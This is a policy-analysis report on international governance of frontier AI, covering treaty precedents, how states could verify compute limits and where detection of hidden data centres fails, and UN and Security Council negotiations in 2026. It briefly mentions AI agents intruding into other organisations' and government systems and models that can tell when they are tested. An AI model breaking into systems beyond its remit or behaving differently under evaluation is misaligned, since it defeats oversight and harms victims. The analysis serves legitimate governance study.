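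A company can also respond to a strict law by withholding its products. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its new open models that handle images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The American government can retaliate as well, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If the Commission fines OpenAI, European exporters of cars or wine could face tariffs, and EU governments would have to decide whether to keep supporting a law that hurts their trade.

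## Whether a binding agreement could be made, checked and enforced

The EU can fine a company in California because 27 countries agreed by treaty to accept common laws and a court that enforces them. A worldwide agreement on AI would have no such court, and any member could leave. Treaties like that have a mixed record at best.

### What studies of treaties have found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first attempt to combine all the statistical research on what treaties achieve, in the journal *PNAS*. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

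Trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

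Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only treaty design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Small groups of countries also negotiated more effective treaties than large groups did, and treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect. These findings are discouraging for Guterres's framework, which relies on oversight and transparency, specifies no penalty and would come from an organisation with 193 members.

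However, the review can't show that such treaties are useless. Every UN member except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have almost no outsiders to compare the members with. A security treaty's success is also hard to measure when success means that a country did not build a weapon. And treaties with penalties may seem to work better only because governments accept penalties more readily when they already plan to comply. If so, adding a penalty to an AI treaty might mainly reduce the number of countries that sign it.

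### Four precedents

An average over 53 treaties also hides large differences between them. Guterres has compared AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and two other agreements are at least as useful as comparisons.

| Agreement | Main duty | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | States without nuclear weapons must not acquire them, and must account for their nuclear material | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
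| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) | States apply common safety standards or give notice that they differ | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators | Other countries refuse the state's aircraft |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | States phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | A committee reviews the figures that states report each year | The state gets help to catch up, then warnings, and can lose trading rights under the treaty |
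| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | States must not develop, make or keep biological weapons | Nobody | Another state can complain to the Security Council |

IAEA inspectors check a country's uranium and plutonium against its records, seal containers and install cameras. Something similar might work for AI chips, because they also come from a few plants that outsiders can watch. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, points out that computing power has far more civilian uses than bomb material does. Undeclared weapons-grade uranium is a violation in itself, but 50,000 AI chips might be used for weather forecasting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspections, whereas an AI agreement would mainly have to check the two leading AI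 powers.

The nuclear treaty's checks have sometimes worked better than its penalties. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite years of pressure.

Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can ground airlines, though ICAO itself can't. The United States limits flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of ICAO standards, and the EU publishes a list of airlines it bans. In the same way, Brazil could refuse to admit a frontier AI model unless the developer's home government had tested it to a common standard. The comparison fails for attacks by AI agents from abroad, because they don't have to arrive somewhere officials can inspect them, as foreign planes do.

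The Montreal Protocol is the most successful environmental treaty. Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol* (2023) recounts how two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on the treaty 13 years later, and its members have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals it covers. The treaty banned trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to alternatives. Ronald Reagan, who generally opposed regulation, signed up the United States, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

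An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's trade rule by letting members sell advanced chips only to other members. But the ozone treaty was made in easier circumstances, since chemical companies had substitutes to sell and no army thought it needed the banned products to win a war. The ozone treaty is also unusually easy to check because banned chemicals show up in air samples, whereas an AI training run does not. In 2018 scientists noticed from such samples that someone was making a banned chemical again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

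The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. American officials could make a similar argument against inspecting frontier AI, but it would be weaker, because a frontier training run uses so much electricity that it is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine plant. Training may become easier to hide as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

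### How states could check an AI agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations until outside testers had approved the plan. Each would need to know that the other was using its known data centres as it claimed and had no secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually check this in six largely independent ways: security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Many of the technical tools have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

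The two governments would start by declaring their large computing sites and the number of chips in each. Much of what they need to check these declarations already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for very large sites. Newly made chips are easier to follow, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and three companies make the special memory they need.

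Inspectors could then watch the gates of each site to make sure nobody secretly moved chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests this could be ready in less than two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. There is a good precedent. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

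Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But a steady high power draw could come from training a model or simulating the climate, and no published study shows how often a power monitor would mistake one for the other.

A more promising method is to rerun samples of the work. The developer would save copies of a model at many points during training, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would pick some of the stretches between copies at random, repeat them on their own computers and check whether the results matched. If the records were false for 2% of the stretches and inspectors repeated 100 stretches, they would have an 87% chance of catching at least one false record. Sensors would measure the site's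 power use so that inspectors could check that the declared work accounted for all of it. Researchers still have to build computers that both governments trust and work out how to spot data designed to fool the test.

The tests also have to protect secrets. China would not trust a monitoring device that only Americans had examined, and an American company would fear that a Chinese device was stealing its model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that would record a data centre's traffic in a form both sides could trust, but so far it is a schematic design. Security features built into the chips could reveal even more, though each government would have to trust whoever made the chips.

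A crude alternative that works today is to switch off the chips that inspectors cannot reliably monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would require the chips' owners to do this and inspectors to confirm that the chips stayed off. Governments would probably accept this only if they were already very frightened, since the same chips run services that millions of people use.

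Once inspectors know which model they have, they can give it agreed tests. Government institutes already test frontier models when companies let them, so common tests could begin before new hardware is available. However, some models can tell when they are being tested. Baker and colleagues also warn that confirming a model's score doesn't show that the rule behind the test makes anyone safer.

States could start sharing incident reports and protecting whistleblowers almost immediately. Victims can partly check the reports, as Hugging Face did in July. Whistleblowers are less predictable. A secret project with 2,000 staff is more likely to leak than one with 50, but an engineer on either project who told foreign inspectors about it could go to prison.

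Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding secret sites to be the first task that becomes impossible. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, because it needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

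How much this matters depends on the limit states agree on. The table uses an assumed speed of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

| Chips at a secret site | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and it would be difficult to conceal | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone conceals it | 10 months | 3 days |
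| 1,000 | Probably not | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | No | 79 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10^26 operations looks reasonably easy to police, because a violator would need either a large site or a long time. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the limit at 10^24, which 1,000 hidden chips could reach in a month. States may want a low limit because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model. An agreement on computing will therefore probably get harder to check the longer states wait.

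Other rules could not be checked by satellite. A requirement to run hacking tests in sealed environments might have prevented the July intrusion, but checking compliance would take someone inside the company.

### What would happen to a cheat

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how states should respond once they catch a violation. The Security Council could not punish the United States or China, since either could veto the penalty, so each would have to be able to hurt the other enough to deter cheating.

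The most obvious American penalty would be to stop selling chips, but the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, the United States could replace some of its blanket bans with monitored sales. China would then get chips for joining and lose future deliveries if it cheated. China could also threaten to withhold rare earth metals, as it did in 2025. The United States would run the risk that China might collect several years' worth of chips, then expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Hardware that stopped working without a regularly renewed licence would reduce that risk, but a government would hesitate to run its economy on chips that a rival could switch off.

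### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding agreement on AI already exists on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the systems' risks, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. They report to a conference of the countries that have joined, which can make recommendations but can't impose fines.

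The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July intrusion might have come under that exception if downloading private code and stealing credentials counted as interference.

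Members can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States could probably make Ukraine's choice and join without passing a new law on frontier AI.

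By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but only the EU had ratified it. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the other four must come from member countries. The EU is implementing the convention's requirements for companies mainly through its own AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what companies already had to do.

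The United States signed the convention the day it opened for signature, under Biden, but has not ratified it. The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI in general, which makes ratification unlikely before 2029. China has not signed. More than two years after governments finished writing it, the convention binds nobody, even though it requires little and lets members decide how to treat companies.

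### The talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

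Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text as it got weaker:

- Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- During Friday night the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
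- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still promised to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m. those words had gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The members agreed to spend two years developing "an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate. The members did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

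Løvold, who wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. His account of the last night gives stronger evidence against Russia, which reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". He says the United States had helped to weaken earlier drafts and that other states made concessions to win over both countries. The outcome suits them both because either can use the consensus rule to stop the instrument from becoming binding.

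In 1995, members of the same convention agreed to a binding ban on lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons were in general use. Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban, because armies already use AI to choose targets and the leading powers expect it to matter in their next war. Frontier AI is hard to restrict for the same reasons, and also because a large industry develops it.

### Binding and voluntary rules compared

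Voluntary rules are much faster to agree than a treaty. Trump and six companies agreed the White House Accord within weeks of the September alarm, but a treaty takes years to negotiate and must then pass national parliaments. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a study of the 2003 tobacco treaty, lists this delay among the main disadvantages of treaties, along with the risk that talks fail or produce something unworkable. A treaty on frontier AI that took five years might regulate models no longer in use.

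Treaties may also have much of their benefit before they become law. The 2022 review found the largest effects around the time of signing, smaller ones at ratification and none when a treaty entered into force, according to Democracy Without Borders. Poirier and Hoffman suspect the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. If so, a year of serious talks on Guterres's framework could be useful even if they produced no treaty, although governments may negotiate less seriously if they don't expect a binding agreement.

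More countries will usually join a voluntary agreement than a binding one, and they may promise more in it. An American president can make a political promise alone but needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states obey most treaties because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. The Council of Europe's convention fits that description fairly well.

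The usual argument for binding rules is that states take them more seriously. Voluntary rules can achieve very little. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers that poor countries needed. Four years later, *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* surveyed officials and other experts in four rich countries, and most saw no significant policy change that they could credit to the code. But the 2022 review suggests that a treaty without penalties often does no better. Countries can also leave a binding agreement. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time in January 2026.

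A binding treaty helps governments that are willing to act but fear powerful companies. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay relied on the tobacco treaty and won. A small country that restricted an American AI model might face a similar challenge, and an AI treaty would help it show that the restriction was reasonable.

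It therefore makes sense to use different legal forms for different parts of an agreement. Countries benefit from sharing incident reports and test methods even when some take part half-heartedly, so that part could be voluntary and start next year. A promise to slow AI development is useful to each side only if the other keeps it, so inspections and penalties are worth the extra time they would take.

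### A treaty without the United States or China

Critics of a UN treaty can fairly say that it would have little effect without the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier AI. If 150 other states agreed to limit the size of training runs, OpenAI and DeepSeek could carry on as before.

Countries other than the United States and China also have power, because the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan and memory mostly from South Korea. If those three stopped supplying any developer that refused inspections, they could slow both the United States and China within a year or two. They are very unlikely to try, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. But their position gives them a claim to take part in negotiations.

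Treaties have also started without important powers and had some effect on them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but the American government largely stopped using such mines for many years, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. Countries that gave up a kind of AI while a hostile neighbour kept it might well leave an AI agreement for the same reason.

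The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model for frontier AI. It had considerable effect even before China and France joined in 1992, 22 years after it entered into force. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted it together and belonged from the start. They agreed during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and each could see that the other shared that interest.

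The United States and China could likewise begin with a deal between themselves, an approach supported by evidence that small groups write better treaties. They would not need the UN, and Trump could sign the deal without accepting any global authority over American companies. Other countries could meanwhile agree on incident reporting, compensation for victims across borders and the tests a model must pass before they buy it. Those rules would protect buyers such as a hospital in Barbados from some bad products, but they would not let anyone inspect training runs in the United States or China.

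## How the disagreement has shaped UN negotiations

The United States once led the UN's work on AI, and in March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. American policy changed when Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the country's votes took longer to change, and the texts changed less than the speeches. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the Scientific Panel.

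### The General Assembly from 2024 to 2026

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, raised different concerns when the Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

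The General Assembly then took five main decisions on civilian AI.

| Date | Decision | US position | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Sponsored it | None |
| July 2024 | China-led resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI | Supported it | None |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel and a dialogue | Joined the consensus | None |
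| August 2025 | Resolution setting up the Panel and the Dialogue | Did not ask for a vote | None |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | Voted against | 117 to 2 |

The March 2024 resolution encouraged countries to develop their own rules for AI and acknowledged that the UN could help them agree on what makes AI safe. More than 100 countries co-sponsored it, including China. It covered only non-military AI, and the Assembly kept that limit when it set up the Panel and the Dialogue. The limit is probably the clearest American influence on the UN's AI institutions, and it dates from when the United States supported them.

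UN members unanimously endorsed the August 2025 resolution seven months into Trump's second term, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. Any country could have asked for a vote, but the United States didn't, perhaps because neither of the bodies the resolution created would be able to make rules.

A month later, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in a speech to the Security Council. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported Washington's argument that the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology.

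CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration wanted to spread its standards by exporting American technology. If Kenya built its health service on American chips, cloud computing and models, for example, it would get American technical standards without anyone negotiating a text. The administration also thought China's influence over international AI talks was growing, which gave it another reason to avoid them.

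American votes began to change that autumn. The United States had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against a similar one, which passed in committee by 156 votes to 5. Russia also voted against it.

In the February 2026 vote on the Scientific Panel, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The vote shows how isolated the United States was, but it is weaker evidence of worldwide support for the Panel, because 72 of the 193 UN members did not vote.

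The United States opposed global governance of AI but would endorse shared aims as long as nobody had authority to enforce them. Kratsios said again in New Delhi a week later, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The next day the United States joined more than 80 countries, including China, in a voluntary declaration on secure and trustworthy AI.

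The Global Dialogue met in Geneva that July. Guterres used it to announce a Global Fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise, his child safety pledge and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental impact, as Hickok and colleagues recount. Under the 2025 resolution, the Dialogue's two co-chairs summarise the discussion, so countries don't have to negotiate a joint text. The Geneva meeting therefore produced no resolution for the United States to vote against and no promises that the Dialogue's supporters could hold anyone to.

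In September 2025, Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, called the new institutions "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to have little power in practice, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. The second session will be in New York in 2027.

### The leaders' statement of 21 September

The day before Guterres and Trump addressed the General Assembly in September 2026, a group of governments tried to get ahead of the UN's slow process. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for control of frontier AI. The official text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

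1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

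The first version of the appeal had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Slightly more than half of the countries were European. The others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, the number of countries had reached 21, and the appeal remained open to more.

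*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), AFP's account in The Jakarta Post, described the measures as "binding", which goes a little further than the signed text. In the text, "mandatory" describes testing that companies are asked to do. A company can require its own engineers to test but drop the requirement the next year, so only a law or a treaty would make testing binding. The signatories probably had laws in mind, but they did not promise to pass any. Eight of the first 20 countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already requires developers to test the largest models, so the request added little to what those countries were already doing.

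The institution would be a bigger change, because it would call governments together if a company found that its new model could plan a biological attack without expert help. No organisation has that job now. The institution would also have a role in verification, which makes it more specific than the framework Guterres requested. But countries only have to "explore" it, and it is unclear from the text whether it would belong to the UN or grow out of existing arrangements. Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the appeal.

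Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal by 22 September. Russia was not among the first signatories either. So none of the five countries with a veto in the Security Council signed the appeal at its launch, and only three of the ten elected members did (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia).

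The signatories still have some influence. If the Netherlands required independent testing for access to its chipmaking machines, or the EU required it for access to its market, developers would face far more pressure than they do from the appeal.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. Since people could use that expertise to make weapons, France considered AI part of the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

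The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the leaders' appeal, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, Reuters reported. Until then, public debate had mostly been about an attack by one American company's agents on another American company.

#### What the four guests asked for

"The dangers are real and imminent," Yoshua Bengio told the Council, according to Reuters. He named catastrophic misuse, the loss of control over AI and the concentration of power in too few hands. He wanted a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. This would mean funding research as well as regulating companies, because no reliable method of controlling AI exists yet.

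Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua. OpenAI would have struggled to produce such evidence for the models it was testing in July. Someone would also have to judge the evidence, and few governments would now leave that to the developer. Altman also asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of power grids and similar services, and technical experts could warn each other about new weaknesses.

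Dario Amodei divided the work by how much agreement it needed, beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids countries to develop such weapons, so a new agreement would add most if it included the compliance checks that the convention lacks. Amodei also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Countries would notify each other of incidents that mattered to global security.

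Clément Delangue made the most demanding request about incidents, suggesting that companies be required to share full agent traces, which record each step an AI agent took. The outside investigators of the July break-in learned a great deal from such records, but they needed OpenAI's permission to see them. Mandatory sharing would give other defenders the same opportunity. It could also show attackers which methods worked, so a sensible rule would probably let companies withhold some details until the victims had fixed their systems. Delangue also wanted more use of open-source AI, so that capability and control would not stay with a few companies or countries.

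#### How governments replied

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said the worries were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported.

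The warning about drift has some basis. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that created no institutions. In 2025 it created two, and by September 2026 the Secretary-General wanted a framework with independent oversight. An American official could reasonably ask where this would stop. But the warning is a weak objection to what the guests had proposed. A common definition of an AI incident would give no one authority over an American company, and Amodei had suggested that states do the verifying.

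China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a technological "clique" and forcing countries to take sides. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and called for more open-source AI. He also said that technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Chinese companies already face such requirements at home, so this demand mainly pressured American ones.

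The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments "cannot ignore" the AI executives' warnings "because they are right". He wanted a single set of global standards and said Britain would pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies.

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Barrot urged countries to make rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. It also reports that Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said each country should decide on the controls for itself. Russia was thus close to the United States on sovereignty, although it had voted for the Scientific Panel seven months earlier.

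Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued that any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and stability belongs on the Council's agenda. He wanted the Council to act before a disaster, but warned against both too much regulation and too little.

Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November, during Latvia's presidency, and asked again for talks on a weapons treaty and for work towards his framework. By early December the Council had made no binding decision on frontier AI.

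### China's support for the UN and its deal with the United States

China says it wants the UN to govern AI, yet it did not sign an appeal that asked UN members to do more. One likely explanation is that China likes the UN as a forum but disliked what the appeal asked for. Independent evaluators would need access to Chinese models, and Beijing prefers to inspect its companies itself. Pre-release testing is also a bigger commitment for a country whose leading developers publish open-weight models, because nobody can recall such a model if a later test finds a danger.

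The sponsors may have mattered too. Norway and Finland both belong to NATO, and Fu's remark about cliques suggests that Beijing might see a list with so many Western governments as one. In the General Assembly, by contrast, China can count on support from many developing countries that want cheap technology and resent American export controls. China's July 2024 resolution appealed to them.

China does not always insist on working through the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world AI cooperation organisation, which Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai. China may support whichever institution gives it the most influence, as many countries do, but that would not make its arguments about access wrong. Still, other governments should not take China's support for UN governance as a promise to accept UN inspectors.

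China has also been willing to deal with the United States directly. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center on International Cooperation lists "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the main developments around the UN's meetings in September 2026. The deal is close to what Guterres had asked of the leading AI countries.

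The deal is better evidence of what the two governments will accept than their speeches to the Council. The Trump administration rejected global governance and China denounced hegemony, evidently with the United States in mind, but the two rivals still negotiated an agreement. Dealing directly with each other could also be faster than going through the UN. If an AI agent from an American test attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether it was an accident, and a report to a UN office would probably arrive too late to help.

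However, the deal covers only information about incidents, which is a small part of what a slowdown would require. The two governments can warn each other about accidents and still develop AI as fast as before. The deal also doesn't help other countries that an accident might affect. Australia, a US ally, would also have wanted to hear quickly about an American company's agent in Australian government systems.

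### France, Britain and the smaller clubs

France wants both stronger oversight and a larger share of the industry. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries had to be able to audit AI models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also acknowledged a race to develop frontier AI and said France intended to take part. A country trying to catch up has a reason to support rules that slow the leaders and to avoid rules that would slow its own companies. This may help explain why France called the Council meeting but had not signed the appeal.

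In June 2026 France hosted the annual summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States. The leaders promised to coordinate more closely on advanced AI and asked financial and cybersecurity officials to study its effects, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

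Such a scheme could improve safety, because a French or Japanese bank could use the best American models to find security flaws in its software before criminals did. But the United States would decide who counted as trusted. A government that hoped for access might hesitate to support UN rules that Washington opposed.

The United States was fairly open about preferring groups of this kind. That same month Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He added that the government was talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

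Britain's plan for the G20 is more ambitious. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027, Stanciuc reported. All six large countries that Stanciuc listed as missing from the appeal are G20 members, so Britain could bring together most of the governments that matter for frontier AI without asking them to sign a text that others had written. Signing a proposal that the United States and China disliked would also have made it harder for Britain to act as a broker.

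The G20 normally works by consensus, so American opposition could block an agreement there too. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. They could do the same with an AI agreement in 2027, which would show broad support for common standards but would not make OpenAI follow them.

Britain is also working with the countries that signed the appeal. On 12 November it agreed to deepen cooperation on AI with Norway, including on security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway, which launched the appeal, isn't a member of the G20, but it could have some influence there if Britain raised the appeal's ideas in the talks.

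### What developing countries want

Smaller groups such as the G7 and G20 leave out most countries. Barbados belongs to neither, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued at the Bridgetown summit in November that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Xinhua, the participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted rich governments, companies and charities to help provide a basic level of computing power.

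The summit was about AI safety, and its Call to Action urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Such investment could help with safety by letting those countries test AI systems themselves. For example, an American developer may have neither the speakers nor much commercial reason to test whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in a Caribbean creole. A Barbadian institute with computers and trained staff could run those tests. Without such an institute, Barbados would have to trust the developer or a foreign government.

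Building AI capacity could still draw attention and money away from safety. Governments will usually find a new data centre easier to justify to voters than a new testing institute. More computing power in more countries also gives inspectors more to monitor, although regional pools of the size discussed at Bridgetown would be far too small to train a frontier model.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was more concerned with controlling the companies. He told the General Assembly that a few technology firms were promoting a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. Global Times reported that he called a failure to regulate them an "unforgivable historical omission". Brazil was not among the first signatories of the September appeal, although Lula's speech was harsher than the appeal.

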